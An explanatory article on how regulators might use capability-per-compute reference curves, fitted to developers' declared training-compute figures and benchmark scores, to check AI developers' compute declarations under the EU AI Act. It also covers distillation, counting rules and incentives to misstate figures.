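# Capability-per-compute reference curves built on developers' own training-compute figures

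## What a capability-per-compute reference curve is and what it is used for

A capability-per-compute reference curve is a line that researchers fit through data on many AI models. It gives the test score to expect from a model trained with a given amount of computation. Researchers mostly use these curves to compare how efficiently developers train their models. Some policy researchers would also use them to check developers' compute figures, because a model that scores far above the line may have been trained with more computation than its developer admits.

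Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained a model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, but the model does as well on standard tests as models whose developers stated 10²⁵. The difference matters legally in the European Union, where the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The developer's stated figure is a tenth of that threshold, so it does not trigger these duties. The developer may have understated the figure, but it may also have found a better way to train or used a stronger model to help train this one. The regulator has to decide whether the stated figure is plausible given the test scores.

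### Counting the operations

The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP that went into training it. Its declared compute is the number that the developer states, whether or not it is true. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed and describes chips.)

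Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, set out the two standard formulas. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For every token, the model makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction and takes about two operations per parameter. It then makes a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more, for a total of about six. The formula counts only active parameters because some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through a small part of the network.

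The other formula starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or the results of earlier steps.

Both formulas can be applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters, all of them active, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³, or 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed count cited by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06×10²⁵. For the hardware formula, Willison reports in *DeepSeek v3* that training took 30.84 million GPU-hours. Meta used H100 chips, which have a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and would have performed 1.1×10²⁶ operations at full speed over those hours. The two formulas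 agree if utilisation was about 34%, which is an ordinary value. But an outsider who knew only the hours and the chip, and had to guess utilisation anywhere between 20% and 60%, could be wrong by a factor of three.

Honest developers can also use different formulas to calculate training compute. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5×10²⁵ because of this recomputation. Both numbers are defensible, so a regulator that doesn't specify which one it wants will receive a mixture of the two.

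### From test scores to a compute factor

The curve's capability values come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it answers correctly. Raw percentages make a poor vertical axis because they cannot go above 100. Ten times more compute may raise a mid-range score by twenty points, but a model already at 95% can gain at most five.

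Researchers deal with this by converting scores to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the share of correct answers. This is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% becomes zero, and the log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after adjusting the scores for lucky guesses. In their data, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. For a model at 50%, three tenfold increases would lead to 69%, 83% and 91%. The gains in percentage points shrink, but each increase adds the same amount to the log-odds, so a straight line can describe the trend.

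In its simplest form the reference curve is that straight line:

expected log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

The constant a sets the height of the line and b sets its slope. Mertens and colleagues add terms for the release period and the developer, but the logic is the same. A model's residual is its actual log-odds minus the line's value at the model's recorded compute. A model over-performs when its residual is positive and large enough to call for an explanation.

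A residual in log-odds means little to most readers, so analysts restate it as a compute factor, the multiple of compute that would have put the model on the line:

compute factor = 10^(residual / b)

Suppose the curve gives 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP and, with the slope above, 69% at 10²⁵. A model with a declared training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP that scores 69% has a residual of 0.79 and a compute factor of 10, so it performs as if its developer had used ten times the declared compute. If it had scored 63%, the residual would be 0.55 and the factor about 5. The conversion is sensitive to the slope because the slope is in the exponent. If the true slope were half as steep, the same residual of 0.79 would mean a factor of 100.

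The idea is older than its use in verification. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) used a "compute-equivalent gain" to express how much a technique such as better prompting or tool use was worth, comparing a smaller model that had the improvement with a larger one that lacked it. According to the paper, when the two models come from different families, the estimate also reflects differences in their architecture and training data. A larger model that is badly trained for its size, as Google's PaLM-540B was, also makes the smaller model's improvement look more valuable than it is. Both problems also affect a curve that pools models from dozens of developers, where residuals vary widely even when compute is reported honestly.

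### Why a model may over-perform

An inspector is checking whether undeclared compute explains the residual. The developer may have given a false total or left out a stage of training, but several other things can produce the same residual.

Distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can put a model well above the curve. The student gains abilities that the teacher's developer used compute to produce, so its own training run can be small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation uses compute in three places: training the teacher, generating the teacher's outputs, and training the student. Rules on training compute typically count only the student's training. Erben and colleagues propose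 that developers also count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs when the teacher takes part in the student's training, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A developer could follow that rule fully and still have a model well above the curve. The residual is also the same whether the teacher was the developer's own model or a competitor's, copied without permission.

Better methods and data also tend to make a new model look suspicious against a curve built from older ones. Over time, they raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability that a training method yields per FLOP. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, is a clear example. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with probably less than 10% more training compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set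 of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. Part of that gain comes from computation that o1 does while answering, which training-compute figures don't include.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, is a real case like the opening example. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reports that it has 37 billion active parameters, was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and substantially outperforms Llama 3.1 405B. The parameter formula gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of Llama's figure. Willison lists 2.788 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.84 million for Llama, which is about the same ratio.

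Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, thought DeepSeek-V3's low training cost was ordinary. In Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models calls for more chip sanctions*, he said training costs had historically fallen about fourfold a year. He also thought DeepSeek-V3 was about two times behind the leading American models on the scaling curve, so a cost eight times lower than theirs a year earlier would be "on trend". His argument is about money rather than FLOP, and it works less well against Llama 3.1 405B, which was only five months older, because a fourfold yearly gain amounts to less than a factor of two over five months. The rest of the gap needs another explanation. Possible causes are that DeepSeek used a mixture of experts where Meta did not, raised the share of code and mathematics in its training data, and fine-tuned the model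 on outputs of two of its other models, which is a form of distillation. The size of the remaining gap doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether the declared GPU-hours were complete.

The last explanation is that the model saw the test. If the training data includes benchmark questions, by accident or on purpose, the score measures memory. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured this effect in terms of compute. It trained small models on data that contained copies of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and estimated how much compute a clean model, trained without those copies, would need to do as well on the same problems. By its fitted curves, a contaminated model could reach a lower error than a clean model would with infinite compute, because a clean model's error levels off at a floor as compute grows, and a model that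 has memorised the answers can go below that floor. No finite compute factor describes such a model. An inspector can guard against contamination by using new, unpublished questions, but this does not help with distillation or better methods, which give a model real ability.

### The proposal to infer compute from performance

Erben and colleagues apply these curves to enforcement of the AI Act. Their study, which does not represent the Commission's position, considers how the authorities could verify training compute when providers evade the rules by under-reporting it or not reporting it at all. One remedy it names is verification "based on observed performance". More parameters, data and compute steadily lower a model's error in predicting text, and that error predicts benchmark scores, so a regulator could use a model's scores to estimate its training compute.

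For a declared model, the regulator would compare the provider's compute figure with the compute that the model's scores imply. For an undeclared model, it would run the test itself and estimate the compute from the scores. If the estimate was above the threshold, it would ask why the provider had not notified it. The study also suggests spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold. An advantage of this approach is that developers don't have to share sensitive technical information such as architecture, data or chip logs, and anyone who can put questions to the model can run the test.

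The study offers the method only "in theory" and gives no margin of error. It cautions that compute predicts performance on individual tasks poorly and correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks. The test also requires access to the model, so it cannot be used on one that its developer keeps hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Those for finding hidden computing capacity rely on satellites, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and none infers compute from what a model can do. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, so a test that works from the model itself would be useful if it could be made reliable.

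Its main weakness is that fitting the curve requires models whose training compute is already known, and those figures usually come from developers. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameter and token counts that developers had mostly published, and used a third party's estimates for some closed models. Epoch AI enters a developer's reported figure in its database whenever there is one. Current AI laws don't provide more reliable figures, since they rely on companies' own reports of their FLOP, as the forum post *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* points out. The regulator in the opening example would therefore be comparing one declared figure with a curve built mostly from other declared figures.

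This can go wrong in three ways. If developers all understate their compute by the same factor, the curve shifts with them and they all appear honest. If the reference set includes the developers being checked, a developer's false figure pulls the curve towards its own model and shrinks the residual that would have revealed the error. And if analysts inferred some of the compute figures from benchmark scores, those models lie near the curve by construction, which is why Epoch AI warns users of its database to leave such figures out of any study of benchmarks and compute.

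## What developers declare, and their reasons to state too little or too much

European law requires some developers to report a training-compute figure to the European Commission, but the public does not see it, and few leading developers publish one voluntarily. Researchers fitting a reference curve therefore have few declared figures, and developers used different counting rules to calculate them. Developers may also have reasons to prefer a lower or higher number.

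### What the law requires

Providers produce compute figures under two duties in the AI Act. Article 52(1) requires them to notify the Commission when a general-purpose model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers of general-purpose models, including ones far below that threshold, to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists training compute among the items it must contain.

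The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how officials will apply these duties. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

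A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers allocate chips long before training ends, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before they start the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities. The first figure a regulator receives may therefore be a forecast. If the forecast is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute use, since later training can still take the model over the threshold. The notification gives the amount to two significant figures, for example 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how the provider estimated it.

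Developers do not have to submit a compute figure for a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers hand over their technical documentation when the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, requests it. Companies that build products on a model receive separate documentation about its uses, design and data, and the public receives a summary of the training content. The Commission does not list compute among the items for either group. Providers of free and open-source models may not have to keep the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk, the legal category that the threshold is meant to identify. A developer who wrongly puts an open-source model's training compute at 9×10²⁴ FLOP would therefore send no notification and might have no documentation for the AI Office to request.

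The Commission would receive both numbers that a reference curve needs, compute and benchmark scores, when a provider above the threshold argues that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission expects such a provider to submit benchmark results, achieved or forecast, and strongly advises it to add the number of parameters and training examples. Officials could then recalculate the declared compute and compare it with the scores. But providers will only make this argument for models that they want to present as weak, so a curve fitted to these cases would understate the capability to expect from a given amount of compute.

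Under the guidelines, the Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The documentation of these older models, which would show how the curve has moved over time, may therefore arrive last.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Developers above the threshold must publish safety information but need not publish the compute figure, so an outsider learns at most that the figure is above 10²⁶.

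### What developers publish

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the model's training compute. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. That October, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) announced an index of developers' openness and named OpenAI as an example of how the industry was becoming less transparent.

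The index's latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of them about compute. Only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells models to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training run, and only they disclosed a total that included experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the nine points, and Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI earned one each. The companies that disclose least are the ones whose models rank highest in Epoch AI's compute estimates. Developers' own figures are therefore scarcest at the top of the curve, where a regulator most needs to know what score to expect.

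A developer can also stop disclosing. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6.00×10²³ FLOP for the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index and none for 2025. Several companies had first revealed their FLOP in 2024, when the index team asked them to submit reports. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit one in 2024, and 30% in 2025. The average score fell from 58 to 41, but this overstates the decline in transparency because the team replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter. AI21's missing figure is better evidence of a decline, since the team still asked for the compute of the final run in 2025.

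Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, compares the training compute of American and Chinese models, but cautions that it cannot fully substantiate the comparison for recent years because American models "have not directly reported their training compute". That is true of the largest developers, though IBM and Writer are exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, so outsiders lack the inputs for either of the standard formulas for estimating compute.

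Some developers state the inputs but not the total compute. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release their models' weights (the trained values of the parameters), and Wan and colleagues credit all three with disclosing the size of their training data. An outsider can count the parameters in the released files but has to trust the developer about the data size. Even a true data size can mislead, because developers may train on the same text many times. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion training tokens in total. Putting the dataset size into the parameter formula would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

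### How honest developers arrive at different figures

The AI Act sets its threshold for the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training, a phrase developers can read in several ways. Erben and colleagues proposed counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model, with specific exclusions. The Commission chose a broader rule for the threshold, under which providers count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. But for models that do not pose systemic risk, its guidelines define training compute as only the part that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the same model can have two correct figures under the same guidelines.

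An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, partly on synthetic data written by a teacher model with 500 billion parameters. The developer keeps this data private.

| Work | FLOP | Counts towards the EU's 10²⁵ threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 10 trillion tokens | 6×10²⁴ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | 1×10²⁴ | Yes |
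| Generating 2 trillion synthetic tokens, half of them discarded | 2×10²⁴ | Yes |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | 2×10²⁴ | No |
| Failed experiments and abandoned runs | 3×10²⁴ | No |
| Training the teacher on 10 trillion tokens | 3×10²⁵ | No |

The training compute that a developer declares for this model depends on what it counts. Counting only the main run gives 6×10²⁴ FLOP, while the Commission's rule for the threshold gives 9×10²⁴. Counting everything the chips did for the model except training the teacher gives 1.4×10²⁵, and including the teacher's training brings the total to 4.4×10²⁵. The highest figure is about seven times the lowest, and the legal threshold lies between them. An inspector who compared the lowest figure with a curve built from the highest kind would find a compute factor of about 7, even if the developer had reported honestly and hidden nothing.

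Several of the Commission's rules make the count depend on choices that have little to do with the model's ability. Under one of them, providers must count the computation that generated private synthetic data, including text they threw away, but they can leave out the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because others may be unable to tell it from ordinary public text. If the developer in the example put its synthetic data online, its total would fall from 9×10²⁴ to 7×10²⁴ FLOP, although the model would be the same.

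The rules for reused models have a larger effect. A developer that starts training from an existing model's weights must include the compute that went into those weights, but one that uses the model as a teacher can leave out the teacher's training. Suppose two developers both build on Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train. One continues training from its weights and must add all of that compute to its total. The other has Llama generate a trillion tokens of private training text and adds only the compute used to generate them, which is 2 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 10¹², or 8.1×10²³ FLOP. The first developer therefore adds 47 times as much compute as the second for reusing the same model.

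Abandoned runs are harder to classify. The Commission excludes computation that helped only because people learned from it, such as exploratory research or experiments whose results the developer discarded. If the developer later resumes training from the weights of an abandoned run, that run counts because it contributed to the final model. The excluded part can be large. IBM told the index team that it spent $2 million on the final pre-training run of its Granite 3 8B model and another $2 million searching for good training settings.

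The declared figure also depends on when the provider declares it. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, even after release. Later training adds to the total, so an analyst may test a version trained with more compute than the provider originally declared. The analyst has to match the score to the compute figure for the same version, which is difficult when providers update a model frequently without changing the product name.

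Even when developers count the same things, their figures can differ, because the Commission lets a provider use any method that, in its best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30% of the reported value. If a provider reports R, the true amount may lie anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R, so a true amount of 10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with any report from 7.7×10²⁴ to 1.4×10²⁵. Two providers that used that much compute could report figures that differ by nearly a factor of two, and only one of them would notify the Commission. This margin is still small next to the sevenfold range in the table, so a common rule about what to count would help someone fitting a curve more than a tighter margin would.

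### When the declaration is accurate and the teacher is missing

Anthropic has accused MiniMax, a Chinese developer, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. If this is true, MiniMax could declare its own training compute accurately and still leave out nearly all the compute that produced Claude's abilities.

Under the Commission's rules, the developer of a student model trained on Claude's answers would have to count the computation Claude used to write them, if they were not public, but not the computation used to train Claude. The developer could only guess at this amount, because it depends on Claude's parameter count, which Anthropic does not publish. But the amount would probably be small. For a teacher with a trillion active parameters, generating ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would take 2×10¹² FLOP per token × 2×10¹⁰ tokens, or 4×10²² FLOP. If the student's total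 were 10²⁴ FLOP, this would be 4% of it, well inside the 30% margin, so the developer could leave it out by mistake and still report an acceptable figure.

The compute figure is therefore a poor way to detect distillation. Asking developers which other models they used is more direct. Seven of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored disclose the models that their own model derives from, including any teacher model. But a developer that had copied a competitor's model without permission would have a reason to omit it.

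### Reasons to state too little

The index records companies that withhold figures or stop publishing them, which is different from publishing deliberately false ones. The motives below could lead a developer to give a false figure, but they are not evidence that any developer has done so.

The clearest motive for understating compute is to avoid regulation. A provider below 10²⁵ FLOP escapes the extra duties that the threshold triggers. An open-source provider has more to gain, because it may also keep its exemption from technical documentation. The 30% error margin makes understating easier for a model slightly above the threshold, since a provider that had used 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP could report 9.3×10²⁴ and stay within the margin. This would break the rule if the provider knew the true total, because the margin applies to its best judgement, but an outsider would struggle to prove what it knew.

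Understating compute helps a developer less if its model performs very well. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk for its capabilities, whatever its compute, and can fine a provider that failed to give a required notification. Understatement is most useful for a model that is somewhat above the compute threshold but does not stand out on benchmarks. A reference curve is also least likely to reveal the understatement for such a model, because the residual would be small.

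Developers can also lower the figure legally by publishing their synthetic data, or by distilling from an older model instead of continuing to train its weights. Some may have arranged their training this way to fit the rules, so a regulator that later finds many models just below the threshold should not assume that their developers are lying.

Another motive is to appear efficient. A low figure suggests skilled engineers and cheap products, and the attention DeepSeek-V3's declared GPU-hours received shows how much one can help a developer's reputation. A developer can give this impression without stating anything false, by publishing the compute of the final run alone, describing it correctly, and leaving readers to compare it with a competitor's figure for the whole project.

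A developer or state could also understate compute to conceal a training run or the chips used for it. A developer that had obtained chips in breach of export controls might want its declared compute to match the chips it admits to having. Under a treaty that limited training compute, a state might understate the compute of a prohibited run. It could truthfully declare an early stage of training and omit a later stage carried out elsewhere. A treaty body would care most about treaty violations like this, which are hypothetical for now.

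When disclosure is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can say nothing. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold compute figures because they see their computing investments as a competitive advantage. They also point out that IBM discloses everything the index covers about the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral disclose none of it, so the companies evidently have a choice. Once a regulator can demand a figure, a developer that would have stayed silent has to either tell the truth or lie. Honest figures volunteered in the past are therefore weak evidence that companies will be honest when they are forced to disclose.

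### Reasons to state too much

A developer may exaggerate its compute for prestige. Investors and customers may take a very large training run as a sign of money, chips and technical skill, especially before they can test the model themselves. The wish to appear efficient is a reason to understate compute instead, and which motive is stronger probably depends on the company. A newcomer that wants to show it belongs among the leaders gains more from declaring a large figure than one that competes on price.

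Overstating compute can also hide distillation. The model in the opening example had a declared compute of 10²⁴ FLOP and a compute factor of 10. Suppose that figure was true and the developer had distilled a competitor's model. If the developer had declared 8×10²⁴ FLOP instead, the compute factor would have been 1.25 and the model would have looked ordinary. The false figure would still have been below the European threshold, so the developer would not have taken on the duties that come with a larger model. An inspector who looks only for understated compute would miss this.

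To detect an overstated compute figure, the inspector would have to ask for proof that the computation took place. A developer that claims eight times its true compute needs enough chips, electricity and time to account for the claim. A large company may have them, because it runs many other jobs on the same machines and could attribute some of that work to the model.

Developers might also overstate their compute to raise future thresholds. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and updating the thresholds as the field advances, which requires a regulator to know how large the leading runs are. Suppose the regulator set the threshold at a tenth of the largest declared run. A developer whose largest run took 5×10²⁶ FLOP could declare 10²⁷ and raise the threshold from 5×10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Its largest model would still be covered,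 but its models trained with between 5×10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would not.

How far a developer can raise the threshold by overstating its compute depends on the formula. If the regulator set the threshold at the compute of the twentieth-largest model, exaggerating the largest run would not move it, because the same model would still rank twentieth. A developer would have to inflate the figure for a model below the cut-off, and that would move the threshold by only one place in the ranking. A regulator that expects manipulation should therefore prefer a ranking to a fraction of the maximum.

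The European rules on modified models give developers a smaller incentive to declare a higher figure. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original developer declares 3×10²⁴ FLOP, others can use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model before those obligations apply. If it declares 6×10²⁴, they can use twice as much. A developer that wants many companies to build on its model therefore has some reason to choose the higher of two defensible figures.

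## How a reference curve is fitted: a study of 809 models

Mertens and colleagues studied how much of a language model's performance comes from the compute used to train it and how much from methods that only its developer has. Although they were not looking for false declarations, they had to fit a reference curve to answer their question, and they describe in detail where each part of their data came from.

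### The equation

The researchers fitted this equation to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025:

log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The constants a and b work as in the simple curve. The period effect raises or lowers the line for all models from the same period. The researchers measured the later two of the three periods against the first, which ended in September 2023. The developer effect shifts the line for all models from one company. Ten companies, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek, have their own effect. The researchers grouped the other developers by size and used the small ones as the baseline. The model effect is the residual left after accounting for compute, date and developer. The researchers fitted all the other terms by least squares, which minimizes the sum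 of the squared residuals.

Meta's Llama 2 70B came out in the first period, so its period effect is zero. The logarithm of its training compute is 23.9, and Meta's developer effect is 0.54. The expected log-odds are therefore:

−21.10 + 0.789 × 23.9 + 0 + 0.54 = −1.70

The curve predicts a score of 15% for Llama 2 70B. The model scored 30% after the adjustment for lucky guesses, so its residual is 0.86 and its compute factor is about 12. Nobody has suggested that Meta underreported the model's training compute by that factor.

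An inspector would probably leave the developer effect out of such a calculation, because it would absorb any understatement that a company makes consistently.

### How much the results vary

The slope of 0.79 is an average over very different models. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 122 models from major developers and split them at the median training compute, the slope was 1.10 for the lower-compute half and 0.47 for the higher-compute half. The table, calculated from their coefficients, shows what each slope would mean for an inspector and how much less compute a model needed in the last period than in the first to reach the same score.

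| Models in the fit | Slope | Compute factor for a residual of 0.79 | Shared efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 10 | 7.5-fold |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 8 | 2.2-fold |
| Smaller half of the 122 | 1.10 | 5 | 1.7-fold |
| Larger half of the 122 | 0.47 | 49 | 51-fold |

The last row matters most to a regulator, which is mainly interested in large models, but that row is based on only 61 models. A residual that looks like a tenfold understatement on the general curve looks like a 49-fold understatement on the curve for large models.

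The researchers report the 7.5-fold gain as their estimate of shared algorithmic progress, or improvements in efficiency that spread across the whole field. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the middle period has almost the same effect as the last one (0.70 against 0.69), which would mean that methods improved sharply around the end of 2023 and then stood still for most of a year. The gains of 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold are too uncertain to distinguish from no gain.

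Differences between developers are larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much, and the largest factor is about 61. The researchers call this advantage "secret sauce" and count good datasets and teacher models as part of it, so some of it may be distillation. Microsoft makes the Phi series of small models, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions as an example of how far synthetic data can reduce training compute. The study counts only the compute used to train the model itself, so it leaves out the compute used to produce such data.

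The most important result for an inspector is the spread among models from the same developer. Among the ten main companies, a model at the 90th percentile of the model effects gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile. If the spread is symmetrical, one model in ten has a compute factor above 6.4 (the square root of 41), even after the equation accounts for its date and developer. If the spread also follows a bell curve, one in a hundred has a factor above 29. An inspector who opened an inquiry whenever the factor exceeded 5 would therefore investigate more than a tenth of all models even if no developer had lied. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the same gap is 186-fold, so a single-subject test would produce even more false alarms.

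The curve can still detect very large discrepancies because training compute varies so much. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. A developer that declared a thousandth of its true compute would be noticeable, but one that declared a fifth would usually fall within the ordinary variation.

### Where the compute figures came from

Most of the 809 models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. The leaderboard listed test scores and parameter counts for models whose weights anyone can download, but not the amount of training data, so Mertens and colleagues collected token counts by hand from developers' model pages and release papers, then applied the parameter formula. They added 87 models from TIGER Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro, whose list includes some scores that developers reported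 themselves. For 16 models, mostly large closed ones, they took parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain, but preferred using them to leaving out important models.

The hand-collected token counts cover 211 base models, meaning models that others adapt by further training. The researchers gave each adapted model the token count of its base, so those 211 models account for 770 entries on the leaderboard. Each count appears in three or four entries on average, and the count for a popular base model appears in many more.

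If a developer trained a base model on 15 trillion tokens but reported 5 trillion, and ten other groups fine-tuned it, all eleven rows would contain a third of the true compute, and each model would look 0.38 log-odds better than it is. These errors would all pull the curve in the same direction, whereas independent errors would partly cancel out. Adding a hundred more adaptations of the same base model would make the curve look better supported without adding any new information about compute. An auditor could correct many rows by verifying the token counts of a few popular base models.

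The compute figures can also be wrong when every developer has told the truth. The study puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10 to the power of 25.8, or about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, which is what the parameter formula gives for all 671 billion of the model's parameters. The researchers appear to have used this total instead of the 37 billion active parameters, which makes the figure about 18 times too high. From that figure, the equation predicts a score of 56% for DeepSeek-V3. The model scored 73%, so its compute factor is about 10. With 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, the figure for active parameters alone, the prediction falls to 31% and the factor rises to about 180. Other mixtures of experts in the data may have the same problem.

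This also affects the researchers' main check on their data. They repeated the analysis without the 16 LifeArchitect.ai models and found the same general pattern in the remaining 793, with compute still the main reason the best models improved. The rerun is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one website's guesses, but it cannot test whether developers' own token counts are accurate, because nearly all the remaining rows depend on them.

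The rerun is also weak at the top of the curve. Without the 16 models, the highest scorer is DeepSeek-V3, which leads Llama 2 70B by 1.8 log-odds. The researchers attribute 1.5 of that to greater compute. If they had counted only active parameters, the same slope would give about 0.5, and most of the lead would have come from something other than compute.

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute that such models use while answering. This was sensible for their question, but it limits how a regulator could use the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The 809-model curve therefore leaves out the kind of model that a regulator would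 now most want to check, and its data stop in March 2025.

### How a curve ages

Algorithmic efficiency rises over time, so an inspector who uses an old curve has to divide a new model's compute factor by the efficiency gained since the curve's data were collected. Calculating that gain requires a yearly rate, and published estimates of the rate differ greatly.

Ho and colleagues first estimated how much capability rises with compute alone by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. With that slope fixed, they measured how fast the best models had improved beyond what their additional compute would explain. They left out distilled models because a teacher's compute would distort the result. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given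 capability falls about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. The range is wide mainly because the estimate depends on which family's slope is used. It is 4-fold a year with LLaMA 2's slope and 20-fold with LLaMA 3.1's. When the researchers followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, used a simpler method. For each of a series of score levels, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute that any model had used to reach that level. The median rate of decline across the levels is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels the author trusts most is about 60-fold. The analysis contrasts these rates with an older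 estimate of 3-fold a year, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only the pre-training stage.

Suppose a developer releases a model in November 2026, two years after the midpoint of the 809-model study's last period. The developer declares 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, but the model performs as well as the old curve predicts for 10²⁶ FLOP, so its uncorrected compute factor is 100.

| Assumed gain per year | Gain over two years | Compute factor after correction |
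|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 9 | 11 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 36 | 2.8 |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 256 | 0.4 |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 3,600 | 0.03 |

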